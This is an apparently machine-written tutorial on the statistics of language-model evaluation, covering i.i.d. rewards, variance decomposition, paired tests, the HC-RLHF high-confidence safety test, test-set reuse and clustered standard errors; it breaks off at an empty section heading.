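# When rewards on sampled prompts are i.i.d., and what goes wrong when two reward models score the same samples

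## Prompts, responses and rewards as random draws

Developers often judge a language model by sampling a response to each prompt in a batch and scoring the responses with a reward model, a separate model trained to rate responses. These scores, called rewards, are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) if the prompts are independent draws from one distribution, each prompt gets one freshly sampled response, and the evaluator fixed the language model and the reward model before drawing the prompts. I.i.d. means that no reward carries information about another and that all rewards follow the same probability distribution. If a second reward model scores the same responses, its rewards are also i.i.d. among themselves. But the two sets of rewards depend on each other because each pair of scores comes from the same prompt and response, so a test that assumes two independent samples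 gives wrong p-values.

The evaluator assumes that each prompt X is drawn from a prompt distribution D. The model under test, called the policy π, samples a response Y from π(.|X), its distribution over possible responses to that prompt. The reward model r then gives the pair a score, R = r(X, Y). This reward is random because both the prompt and the response are sampled. The reward model normally adds no randomness, because it is a fixed function that always gives the same pair the same score.

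Suppose a cooking assistant receives only four questions, all equally common, and has two possible answers to each, which it gives equally often. A real policy has an enormous number of possible responses, but the logic is the same. The scores are invented.

| Prompt X | Reward R, depending on the answer | Prompt-level mean μ(X) |
|---|---|---|
| How long should I boil an egg? | 10 or 6 | 8 |
| What can replace butter in a cake? | 8 or 4 | 6 |
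| Why did my bread not rise? | 6 or 2 | 4 |
| Can I refreeze a fish stew? | 4 or 0 | 2 |

The prompt-level mean μ(X) is the expected reward on prompt X over the policy's possible responses. Its average over the four questions is 5, which is the assistant's expected reward and the quantity an evaluation is meant to estimate.

### Independence, with and without the prompt

Two rewards are independent if learning one leaves the probabilities for the other unchanged. Suppose the evaluator picks a question at random, records the score, puts the question back and picks again. A score of 10 in the first round gives no information about the second. Both rounds also have the same distribution of scores. Scores of 6 and 4 each have probability one quarter, and 10, 8, 2 and 0 each have probability one eighth. The distributions are identical even though the fish stew question is harder and lowers the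 score, because that question has the same chance of being picked in every round.

Either property can fail. If the evaluator doesn't return used questions to this small pool, an egg question in round one rules out another in round two, so the rewards become dependent. If a developer retrains the assistant halfway through, the later rewards follow a different distribution from the earlier ones.

Benchmarks are fixed lists of questions, so treating the questions as random draws requires an assumption. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) assumes that the questions were drawn at random from an unseen, infinite "super-population" of possible questions, and he bases the rest of his statistics on that. The assumption is about how the questions were chosen, so an evaluator has to defend it with evidence of how the benchmark was built.

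Suppose the assistant answers the same question twice. Two quantities are conditionally independent given a third if, once you know the third, learning one tells you nothing more about the other. The two answers are conditionally independent given the prompt. Anyone who knows that the question was about eggs expects the second answer to score 10 or 6 with equal probability, whatever the first one scored. For someone who sees only the scores, the expected score is 5 before any answer arrives. If the first answer scores 10, the question must have been the one about eggs, and the expected score of the second answer rises to 8. If the first scores 0, it falls to 2. The two rewards are independent given the prompt but correlated overall, because both depend on the same μ(X).

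This matters when an evaluator collects several responses per prompt. Miller warns against pooling K answers to each of N questions and computing a standard error as if they were KN independent draws. Rewordings of a question raise the same problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses several paraphrases of each question, so it estimates uncertainty by resampling whole questions rather than single paraphrases.

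### The standard error and the two sources of variance

Variance measures how widely rewards scatter: it is their average squared distance from the mean. In the cooking example the variance is 9, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 3. An average over n i.i.d. rewards scatters much less than a single reward does. Its standard deviation over repeated evaluations is the standard error:

SE = √(Var(R) / n)

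With 100 questions the standard error is 3/10 = 0.3, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.6 points, to either side of the average. Halving the interval takes four times as many questions. In practice the evaluator estimates Var(R) from the observed scores. If every score is 0 or 1, the standard error can be estimated as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers, but this formula does not apply to the graded scores of a reward model. Miller found that the Llama 3 technical report also applied it to fractional scores, which tends to make the intervals too wide.

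The variance of a reward splits into two parts that correspond to the two places where chance enters:

Var(R) = Var(μ(X)) + E[Var(R | X)]

The prompt variance, Var(μ(X)), is the variance of the prompt-level means. The response variance, E[Var(R | X)], is the variance of rewards around their own prompt's mean, averaged over prompts. The four means in the table, 8, 6, 4 and 2, have a variance of 5. Every answer scores 2 points above or below its question's mean, so the response variance is 4 and the total is 9, as before. The rewards of two answers to the same question share only that question's mean, so their correlation is 5/9, or about 0.56. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls these two parts of the variance data noise and prediction noise.

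An evaluator who cannot collect more prompts can still average K responses per prompt, which divides the response variance by K and leaves the prompt variance unchanged. Miller gives an example with right-or-wrong scoring where the chance of a correct answer is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across questions. The prompt variance is then 1/12 and the response variance is 1/6. Using two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.

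Miller advises against reducing variance by lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's responses vary, because doing so changes the policy. In his true-or-false example, a model at temperature zero always gives whichever answer it previously favoured. The response variance falls to zero, but the prompt variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and the total for a single answer per question stays the same. Wang observed much the same on CRUXEval, a benchmark of reasoning about code. Prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total hardly changed. All of Wang's data come from scoring for correctness, so the proportions may well differ for reward models.

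Whether the error bar should include prompt variance depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a model's accuracy on one fixed benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The simple standard error above is valid for the wider population. It is too large for the fixed benchmark because no new questions are being drawn, as NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, points out. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test whose questions are public, where only the fixed list counts. Most evaluators want to generalise beyond their benchmark, so they have to include the prompt variance.

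The same NIST summary gives an example where the average score doesn't reveal the split. A set of language models scored about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, reading simple tables and spotting invalid arguments. The models were more consistent when a question was repeated in the table task than in the argument task, but their performance varied more from one question to another.

### Comparing two averages

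An average reward means little until there is another to set beside it. Let A and B be the two rewards under comparison, say those of two cooking assistants. Their covariance, Cov(A, B), is the average product of their deviations from their own means. It is positive if the two tend to be high together and zero if they are independent. The variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

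Suppose a rival assistant scores on average one point higher than the first on every question, with the same scatter of 2 points either way. If each assistant gets its own random questions, the covariance between their scores is zero and the difference has a variance of 9 + 9 = 18. If both answer the same questions, the covariance is 5, because the prompt-level means rise and fall together. Wang shows that responses sampled independently to the same prompt add no covariance of their own. The variance of the difference therefore drops to 18 − 2 × 5 = 8. With 50 questions per assistant, the standard error of the difference between the averages is 0.6 with separate questions and 0.4 with shared ones.

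Wang explains the gain with an analogy to school exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, last year's questions may have been easier. If both took the same exam, easier questions can't explain the ten-point gap, so it is stronger evidence that the second student is better.

A hypothesis test turns such a comparison into a decision. The null hypothesis here is that the two assistants have the same expected reward. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true, and the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below a level chosen in advance, usually 0.05. The false positive rate, which is the probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis, matches the chosen level as long as the test's assumptions hold. Power is the probability of detecting a difference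 that exists. For the one-point difference between the assistants, a test at the 0.05 level has a power of about 38% when the standard error is 0.6 and about 71% when it is 0.4.

Power of that order is low by the usual standard of 80%. Miller calculates that detecting a difference of 3 percentage points with 80% power takes about 969 independent questions, if both models answer all of them, their scores have a correlation of 0.5 and there is no response variance. If each model answered its own set of questions instead, the same formula would give about 1,450 per model.

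The choice of test has to follow the way in which the evaluator collected the scores. NIST's *T TEST*, a reference page for the institute's statistics program Dataplot, sets out the standard formulas. Both tests divide the difference between the averages by an estimate of its standard error, and they differ only in that estimate:

- Two-sample test: √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B), where s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the two lists and n_A and n_B their lengths. (A variant pools the two standard deviations.)
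- Paired test: s_diff/√n, where s_diff is the standard deviation of the differences within the n pairs.

The two-sample formula has no covariance term, so it is correct only if the covariance is zero. This is why the textbook chapter *Comparing Two Means Using Independent Samples* lists as its first assumption that the samples for the two groups "are drawn independently". The paired formula does not need this assumption because the variance of the differences already includes any covariance between A and B. The paired test does require the pairs to be independent of one another, so repeated or reworded prompts can still invalidate it. It also requires matched lists of equal length. Dataplot runs the unpaired test unless the user types the word PAIRED.

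### Three designs

When each policy gets its own random draw of prompts, the rewards for one policy are independent of the rewards for the other. Their covariance is zero, so a two-sample test is appropriate.

With shared prompts, each policy samples its own responses to the same prompts. The two lists of rewards are dependent because both policies' mean rewards vary with the prompt, but the two rewards on any one prompt are independent given that prompt.

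With shared responses, two reward models score the same set of answers from a single policy. One might rate the cooking assistant's helpfulness while the other, a cost model, rates how harmful its advice is. The two scores are dependent through the shared answer as well as the shared prompt, so even someone who knows that the question was about eggs can learn something about one score from the other.

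## One response to each held-out prompt: the HC-RLHF safety test

All three designs need a list of rewards that is i.i.d. within itself. The simplest way to get one is to sample one response to each prompt in a set that the developer kept out of training. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, use this design to decide whether a trained model is safe enough to release. Their procedure, HC-RLHF, builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a developer trains a reward model on people's choices between responses and then trains the policy to get high rewards from it. They also prove explicitly that the scores in their safety test are i.i.d., so a reader can check each condition against a real procedure.

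### How the test works

The developer trains two scoring models on human comparisons of responses: a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model C for harmfulness. The developer then splits the prompts into two parts. The first part is for training a candidate policy to be as helpful as possible while its average cost stays below a threshold τ. The second part is for the safety test, in which the cost model scores the candidate's responses to m held-out prompts. From these costs the developer computes an upper bound on the candidate's expected cost:

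upper bound = C̄ + t · s/√m

Here C̄ is the average of the m costs, s is their standard deviation, and t is the value that a Student's t variable exceeds with probability δ. The developer chooses δ, the acceptable probability of an error, in advance. If the upper bound is at or below τ, the developer releases the candidate. Otherwise the procedure returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to an earlier model.

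Chittepu and colleagues held out 4,000 prompts and set δ to 0.1, which makes t about 1.28. If the costs had a standard deviation of 4 (an invented figure), the margin t · s/√m would be 0.08. With a threshold of 0, a candidate with an average cost of −0.10 would pass and one with an average of −0.05 would fail.

An unsafe candidate has an expected cost above τ, and the developer releases it only if the upper bound on that cost is at or below τ. Releasing an unsafe candidate therefore requires the bound to be below the true expected cost, which happens with probability at most δ if the bound is valid.

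This limits how often the whole procedure releases an unsafe model. It doesn't mean that a released model is safe with 90% probability. If a developer produced only candidates slightly above the threshold, up to 10% of them would pass, and every released model would be unsafe.

Guarantees of this type come from the Seldonian framework, which Thomas and colleagues published in 2019. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) contrasts them with conformal guarantees, which bound the expected loss only on average and so permit occasional violations.

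HC-RLHF also makes the training constraint stricter than the test requires, by adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost. This makes a candidate more likely to pass the test, but the guarantee doesn't depend on it, because the upper bound uses only the held-out costs.

### Why the costs are i.i.d.

Chittepu and colleagues argue that the held-out data points are independent and that the same cost model turns each into one number, so the numbers are i.i.d. This is correct, but it assumes that the prompt-response pairs are already i.i.d. If the policy samples its responses, one also has to show that the pairs are i.i.d.

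A computer samples a response by using random numbers to pick one word or word fragment after another. Let U stand for all the random numbers it uses on one prompt. The response is then Y = g(X, U), where the policy and its sampling settings determine the function g. The reward is

R = r(X, g(X, U)) = f(X, U)

Suppose that the pairs (X₁, U₁), …, (Xₙ, Uₙ) are i.i.d. and that the policy and the reward model are fixed. Then f is the same function for every prompt. For any two sets of values A and B,

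P(R₁ ∈ A and R₂ ∈ B) = P(f(X₁, U₁) ∈ A and f(X₂, U₂) ∈ B)

= P(f(X₁, U₁) ∈ A) · P(f(X₂, U₂) ∈ B)

= P(R₁ ∈ A) · P(R₂ ∈ B)

The second line holds because the two pairs are independent, and the same argument works for all n rewards together. The rewards are also identically distributed, because every pair (X, U) has the same distribution and f is the same for each. For the safety test, r is the cost model C. If the scorer is random, for instance a language model that samples its verdict, U can include the scorer's random numbers.

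The rewards are i.i.d. even if the responses aren't random, because the prompts are random draws. Under greedy decoding, for example, the policy always picks the most probable next word, so g doesn't depend on U and the reward is r(X, g(X)). But greedy decoding changes the policy, so a test on greedy responses supports releasing the model only with greedy decoding.

The candidate depends on random training data, but we can treat it as fixed because the held-out prompts are independent of everything that went into training. Whichever candidate training produces, the held-out prompts are still i.i.d. draws from D. The error probability is at most δ for each possible candidate, and therefore at most δ overall.

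### Which responses the cost model scores

The average cost must also be an unbiased estimate of the expected cost of the candidate's own responses, meaning that its expected value equals that expected cost. The candidate therefore has to generate the responses to the held-out prompts itself.

Chittepu and colleagues don't make clear whether the candidate generates the responses used in the safety test. They describe the data as a set of prompts, but their algorithm runs the test on held-out pairs of a prompt and a response, with no step in which the candidate generates the response. Their proof of unbiasedness treats the pairs the same way. If these were stored responses from another model, the costs would still be i.i.d., but every candidate would receive the same upper bound. Presumably the candidate answers each held-out prompt before the cost model scores it, in which case the proof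 holds.

*Certified Safety Curation* (2026) includes a comparison in which the cost of stored runs was a poor guide to the cost of a policy trained on them. The researchers kept only low-reward recorded runs of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. These runs had an average cost of 39.9, compared with 115.4 for the whole collection, but a policy trained to imitate them had a cost of 109 when it ran. For their certificate of expected cost, the researchers used 2,000 fresh runs of the final policy instead of stored runs.

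The threshold needs a correction too. Chittepu and colleagues define a candidate as safe if its expected cost minus τ is at most zero, but their algorithm uses the raw costs as its estimates and compares their upper bound with zero. This makes no difference when τ is 0, but when τ is −12, a candidate with an average cost of −5 could pass the test as printed, although that average is 7 points above the threshold. Subtracting τ from every cost fixes this and leaves the estimates i.i.d.

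### How the conditions fail

**One seed for every prompt.** Software generates its random numbers from a starting value, the seed. If the evaluator resets the seed before each prompt, every prompt gets the same U. The rewards are still identically distributed, but they are no longer independent, and the variance of their average is

Var(R̄) = Var(E[R | U]) + E[Var(R | U)]/n

The first term doesn't shrink as n grows. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the cooking assistant gives the better or the worse of its two answers. With a new toss for each of 100 questions, the standard error is 0.3, as before. With one toss for the whole run, the assistant gives all its better answers, which average about 7, or all its worse ones, which average about 3. The variance of the average is then 4 + 5/100 = 4.05, so the true standard error is about 2.

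The evaluator can't detect this from the scores, which vary only from question to question within the run. The usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.22, and the 95% interval would almost never include the true value of 5. The effect is probably much smaller for a real policy, because the same random numbers lead to unrelated words on different prompts. Setting the seed once at the start of a run is harmless, because the generator then produces new numbers for each prompt.

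**Training on the test prompts.** If the developer trained the policy on the held-out prompts, the policy may do better on them than on new ones. The average cost would then be too low, and the standard error would not reflect this bias. Training the cost model on those prompts also invalidates the proof, because f then depends on the test data. The direction of that error is harder to predict, because the cost model may exaggerate both high and low costs on prompts it has seen.

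Repeated prompts make this easy to do by accident. Chittepu and colleagues took their human comparisons from *BEAVERTAILS* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), whose larger release has 333,963 annotated question-answer pairs but only 16,851 distinct prompts. One HC-RLHF experiment used 72,000 training samples and 4,000 test samples. If all 76,000 came from this data set, each prompt appeared at least 4.5 times on average, so a random split by row would put nearly every test prompt in the training set too.

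Chittepu and colleagues do not report whether they split the data by row or by prompt, or whether they kept the test prompts out of the cost model's training data. The safe method is to divide the distinct prompts before training any model.

If the evaluator standardises rewards within the batch, by subtracting the batch average from each one and dividing by the batch's standard deviation, the n results always add up to zero, so any two of them have a correlation of −1/(n − 1). Their average is zero for every policy and can't show whether a policy is safe. Standardising with constants from earlier data would not cause these problems.

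HC-RLHF uses batch-dependent scores in training, which makes learning more stable. The policy gives two responses to each prompt, and training subtracts each response's reward from the other's, so the two adjusted rewards are exact opposites. Training also uses a running average and standard deviation of recent costs. None of this affects the safety test, which applies the cost model to each response separately.

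**Reacting to earlier rewards.** If the developer updates the policy after each reward, later rewards depend on earlier ones. With fresh prompts, the average reward is still an unbiased estimate of the average performance of the versions tested, but not of the final version's performance. Choosing prompts based on earlier rewards also biases the average. For example, an evaluator who follows every harmful answer with another question on the same topic will collect too many harmful answers.

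Even the decision to stop sampling prompts can depend on the rewards. Suppose a developer runs the test at δ = 0.1 after 2,000 prompts and, if the candidate fails, again after 4,000 in total. A candidate whose expected cost is exactly at the threshold has about a 15% chance of passing either test.

### Testing many candidates on the same prompts

A developer whose candidate fails will probably train another and may want to test it on the same held-out prompts. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains why this is a problem. The first model's evaluation is valid because the developer chose that model without contact with the test set. But the developer chose the second model after seeing how the first one performed, so information about the test set may have influenced the choice.

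If the developer fixes k candidates in advance, testing each at δ/k keeps the probability of releasing any unsafe candidate at or below δ, even though the tests share prompts. For ten candidates, t rises from 1.28 to 2.33, and the margin in the invented example grows from 0.08 to 0.15.

This correction generally fails if the test results influence the next candidate, as *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) points out. The alternative is to use a new test set for each candidate, which takes more prompts. For scores between 0 and 1, the paper's formula requires about 1,060 prompts to estimate ten fixed models to within 0.05 with 90% confidence on a shared test set, compared with about 10,600 in total if each model gets a new one.

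*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) compares the largest possible errors when an evaluator estimates k averages, one per candidate, from one test set of size n. The largest error is proportional to √(log k/n) if the candidates are fixed in advance, but can be proportional to √(k/n) if each candidate depends on earlier results. Ignoring constants, these are about 0.03 and 0.16 for 100 candidates and 4,000 prompts.

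In the experiment in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), an analyst used a holdout set to select variables and then used it again to check the resulting classifier, which led to overfitting. According to the paper, resampling the same data with cross-validation or the bootstrap would not have prevented this. The paper proposes a "reusable holdout", an algorithm that controls what the analyst learns from the held-out data.

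In practice, reusing a test set often does less damage than these worst cases. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) discusses replications in which researchers built new test sets for the image benchmarks ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The models that did better on the old test sets also did better on the new ones, and there was little or no sign of overfitting from repeated use. This is more reassuring for rankings than for a safety threshold, because absolute performance generally dropped on the new sets, and a drop can change the result of a threshold test whatever its cause.

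An HC-RLHF developer can avoid most of the problem by looking only at whether each candidate passed and stopping at the first success. Every earlier result is a failure, so the developer could have chosen the order of candidates in advance. The simple δ/k correction is therefore still valid for a planned maximum of k attempts, unless the developer uses the costs of individual responses to improve the next candidate.

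### Sampled prompts and fixed prompts

The proof relied on the prompts being random. If the evaluator treats them as a fixed list, the rewards are still independent as long as each prompt gets its own random numbers, but they are not identically distributed. For example, the cooking assistant can score 10 on the egg question but never on the fish stew question.

With fixed prompts, only the response variance counts, so for 100 questions, 25 of each type, the standard error is √(4/100) = 0.2 rather than 0.3. This standard error applies only to the assistant's performance on those 100 questions. With greedy decoding, the responses would not vary, so the standard error would be zero.

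*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) gives an extreme example with right-or-wrong scoring, in which a model always solves half the problems and never solves the other half. Its score is 50% in every run, so there is no sampling error for this list of problems. The i.i.d. formula still uses a variance of 1/4 per problem, all of which comes from differences between problems.

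Real benchmarks can be close to this extreme. Ye fitted a distribution of success rates to data from repeated attempts at the same problems and considered the event that a model solves a problem at least k times in 128 attempts. With fixed problems, the variance was typically 6% of what it would be with newly drawn problems. The choice of target can also change a comparison. Keller and colleagues note that two models may differ significantly on a fixed benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population of questions.

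The HC-RLHF guarantee concerns the expected cost over the whole prompt distribution, so the test prompts have to be a random sample. They also have to come from the distribution the model will face in use. Ji and colleagues built their data set from red-team prompts, which people wrote to provoke harmful answers. A test on such prompts estimates the expected cost under hostile questioning, which may be quite different from the expected cost in everyday use. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes the same prompt distribution in training and deployment, and that it can weaken when users change how they phrase harmful requests.

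### Small samples and rare harm

I.i.d. costs can have any distribution, but the t bound is exact only if they are normally distributed. Chittepu and colleagues assume normality in their theorem and justify the assumption with the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many i.i.d. values is approximately normal even if the values are not.

The number of values needed depends on the distribution. Suppose a candidate's responses have a cost of −0.1 with probability 99% and a cost of 20 with probability 1%. The expected cost is about 0.1, so the candidate is unsafe at a threshold of 0. A test with 100 prompts has a 37% chance of producing no harmful response. In that case, every observed cost is −0.1 and the standard deviation is zero, so the upper bound is also −0.1 and the developer releases the candidate. The error probability is therefore 37% instead of 10%, even though the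 costs are i.i.d.

With 4,000 prompts, about 40 harmful responses would appear, and this candidate would almost certainly fail. An unsafe candidate could pass the larger test in the same way only if harmful responses were as rare as 1 in 4,000, and each would then need a cost above 400 to make the candidate unsafe on average. Costs that high seem implausible, since the thresholds in the HC-RLHF experiments range only from 0 to −12. The normal approximation is therefore a minor concern for a test of this size.

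Confidence intervals based on the CLT are less reliable for small benchmarks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated right-or-wrong evaluations with a known true accuracy. With 100 questions, 95% CLT intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall was worse with fewer questions. They accept that CLT intervals work well with thousands of questions. For small sets, they recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older method for proportions. If a model gives no harmful responses to 100 prompts, the CLT interval for its rate of harm has zero width, whereas the 95% Wilson interval extends up to 3.7%.

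Chittepu and colleagues also give a version of their test that doesn't require normality. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any i.i.d. costs between known limits a and b, and replaces the margin with (b − a)√(ln(1/δ)/(2m)). A bound by Maurer and Pontil also requires known limits but uses the observed variance, which makes it much tighter than Hoeffding's when most costs are close together. *Certified Safety Curation* uses the Maurer–Pontil bound for its certificate. The table compares the margins for 4,000 costs and δ = 0.1, with an invented standard deviation of 4 and invented limits of −20 and 20.

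| Upper bound | Assumption besides i.i.d. costs | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Student's t | The average is approximately normal | 0.08 |
| Maurer–Pontil | Costs lie between known limits | 0.22 |
| Hoeffding | Costs lie between known limits | 0.68 |

Another advantage of Hoeffding-type and Maurer–Pontil-type bounds is that they require independence but not identical distributions. They therefore remain valid for a fixed list of prompts, as Ye shows for right-or-wrong scores, although they are wider than necessary.

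A cost model's outputs normally have no built-in limits, so the developer has to impose them. Raising costs below −20 to −20 is safe because it can only increase the average. Lowering costs above 20 to 20 is unsafe because it understates the cost of the most harmful responses, and the bound then applies only to the capped cost.

Even if the bound on the mean cost is exact, a candidate can pass the test and still give harmful responses. Very safe responses to some prompts can make up for unsafe responses to others, a problem that Peng, Guo and colleagues (2025) call "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. If 90% of responses have a cost of −5 and 10% have a cost of 20, the average is −2.5 and the candidate passes at a threshold of 0. A developer who wants to limit the share of harmful responses can score each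 response as 1 if its cost is above 0 and as 0 otherwise. These scores are also i.i.d., because the same fixed function is applied to each of the i.i.d. costs, so the Wilson interval applies to them.

### The experiments

Chittepu and colleagues tested the guarantee with Qwen2-1.5B, the smallest of their three language models. They ran HC-RLHF 30 times with δ = 0.1, a threshold of 0 and a training set of 1,000 samples. All 30 candidates passed the safety test and were also safe when checked on a large held-out data set.

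Seeing no failures in 30 trials only narrowly supports a failure rate below the 10% that the theory allows. If the true rate were 10%, there would still be a 4% chance of seeing none, and the one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%. These calculations assume independent trials. The training sets were bootstrap resamples, drawn repeatedly from the same data, so the trials were not independent and the real uncertainty is probably larger.

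The experiment also never gave the safety test an unsafe candidate to reject. Every candidate was safe, so the failure rate would have been zero without the test. The result shows that the cautious training produces safe candidates in this setting, at least according to the cost model.

In another experiment, Chittepu and colleagues compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that constrains the average cost during training but has no safety test. They used Llama 3.2-3B, with 72,000 samples for training and 4,000 for the safety test. HC-RLHF produced a safe model at all five thresholds (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12), while Safe RLHF did so only at the first three. They ran only one trial, which they acknowledge is too few to estimate a failure rate. They don't report the safety test rejecting any candidate, so HC-RLHF's advantage at −9 and −12 may come entirely from its stricter training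 constraint.

Both experiments used the same cost model for training and for deciding which models were safe, so neither would reveal harm that the cost model fails to detect. As a separate check, Chittepu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare the two methods' responses to 100 unseen prompts. For Llama 3.2-3B, it judged the HC-RLHF response less harmful on 46 prompts and more harmful on 29, with 25 ties. A sign test, which leaves out the ties, gives a p-value of about 0.06, the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven. For Qwen2.5-3B, the split was 49 to 33, with a p-value of about 0.10. Both results favour HC-RLHF, but neither is significant at the 0.05 level.

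A more direct experiment would run the safety test many times, with fresh prompts each time, on a candidate whose expected cost is known to be slightly above the threshold. If the guarantee holds, the candidate should pass at most about 10% of the time. This would require no retraining, and 1,000 runs would estimate the pass rate with a standard error of about one percentage point.

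## Grouped prompts and repeated responses: reading benchmarks and a sycophancy audit

The HC-RLHF safety test needs only one response to each held-out prompt, which keeps its costs independent. Many evaluations instead collect several responses to each prompt or use groups of related prompts, such as sixteen questions about one passage. The average reward is usually still a fair estimate. But rewards within a group tend to be correlated, so the usual standard error is too small and the evaluator rejects true null hypotheses too often.

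### How much a repeated response is worth

Let R₁ and R₂ be the rewards of two separately sampled responses to the same prompt X. Their covariance has two parts:

Cov(R₁, R₂) = E[Cov(R₁, R₂ | X)] + Cov(E[R₁ | X], E[R₂ | X])

The first part is zero because the responses are independent given the prompt. In the second part, both expectations equal the prompt-level mean μ(X), and the covariance of μ(X) with itself is its variance. The covariance of two rewards from one prompt is therefore the prompt variance. Dividing it by the total variance gives the intraclass correlation:

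ρ = Var(μ(X)) / Var(R)

For the cooking assistant, ρ is 5/9.

Now suppose the policy gives K responses to each of n prompts. The variance of the sum of the K rewards on one prompt consists of K variances and K(K − 1) covariances, and each covariance equals ρ · Var(R). Dividing by K² and then averaging over n independent prompts gives

Var(R̄) = Var(R)/(nK) · [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. An evaluator who treats all nK rewards as independent leaves it out. Dividing nK by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent rewards that would estimate the average equally well.

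In Miller's right-or-wrong example with uniformly distributed difficulty, the prompt variance is 1/12 and the response variance is 1/6, so ρ = (1/12)/(1/4) = 1/3. With four responses per prompt, the design effect is 1 + 3 · 1/3 = 2, so 4n responses estimate accuracy as precisely as 2n independent ones. The table shows the result for 100 prompts, including how often a 95% confidence interval contains the true accuracy when the evaluator ignores the grouping.

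| Responses per prompt | Total responses | Design effect | Effective sample size | Coverage of the naive 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 95% |
| 2 | 200 | 1.33 | 150 | 91% |
| 4 | 400 | 2 | 200 | 83% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 4 | 250 | 67% |

Sampling four responses per prompt instead of one reduces the true standard error from 5 percentage points to about 3.5, but the naive formula gives 2.5.

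However many responses the evaluator collects, the effective sample size can't exceed n/ρ, which is 300 in this example. The limit can be very low when a language model repeatedly rates one item. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports intraclass correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 for such ratings on the VerifyBench benchmark. Ten ratings of an item were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

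### Questions about the same passage

Different prompts can also form a group. In reading-comprehension benchmarks such as DROP and RACE-H, several questions refer to the same passage. MGSM, a set of school maths problems, contains each problem in ten languages. If a model misreads a passage or can't solve a problem, it will probably answer several prompts in that group incorrectly.

The responses are still independent given the prompts, so the covariance of two rewards from different prompts in a group is Cov(μ(X₁), μ(X₂)). This is at most the prompt variance, so a second question about the same passage adds at least as much information as a second answer to the same question.

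Miller recommends clustered standard errors for these benchmarks ("cluster" is the statistical term for such a group). The formula starts with the ordinary standard error and adds a term for every pair of scores in the same group:

SE²(clustered) = SE²(naive) + (1/N²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here N is the total number of scores and s̄ is their average. The sum covers all ordered pairs of different scores i and j from the same group. A pair adds to the variance if both scores are above average or both are below, and subtracts from it if one is above and the other below. If the scores in a group are unrelated, the pairs' contributions tend to cancel out and the result is close to the naive standard error. If the scores in a group are identical, each group counts as a single observation.

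Suppose the cooking assistant scores 10 and 6 on two answers about eggs, and 4 and 0 on two about fish stew. The average is 5 and the deviations are 5, 1, −1 and −5. Their squares sum to 52, so the naive variance is 52/16 = 3.25 (dividing by N² for simplicity). The clustered variance also includes the products of deviations within each group. The two egg deviations multiply to 5, as do the two stew deviations, and each product counts twice because the sum includes both orders. The clustered variance is therefore (52 + 20)/16 = 4.5. The same arithmetic applies to a thousand groups, though two are far too few for a reliable estimate.

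Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on the three benchmarks. The last column gives the approximate coverage that follows from his figures if the clustered standard error is correct.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered SE | Naive SE | Ratio | Coverage of the naive 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 1.34 | 0.44 | 3.05 | 48% |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 1.10 | 92% |
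| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.62 | 0.86 | 1.88 | 70% |

The square of the ratio is the design effect. For DROP it is about 9.3, which reduces 9,622 questions to an effective sample size of about 1,030. RACE-H has little more than a third as many questions, but they are equivalent to roughly 2,900 independent ones.

RACE-H averages 3.3 questions per passage, compared with 16.4 for DROP, but group size explains only part of the difference in their ratios. Solving the design effect formula for ρ gives about 0.54 for DROP, 0.28 for MGSM and 0.09 for RACE-H. (The figure for DROP is rough, because the formula assumes groups of equal size.) If RACE-H had the same ρ as DROP, its ratio would be about 1.5 instead of 1.10. An evaluator therefore needs the scores, as well as the benchmark's layout, to work out the correction.

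Miller concludes that the Llama 3 report's confidence intervals for reading-comprehension benchmarks are probably too narrow, because Meta's researchers did not adjust for questions that share a passage.

### Groups without labels

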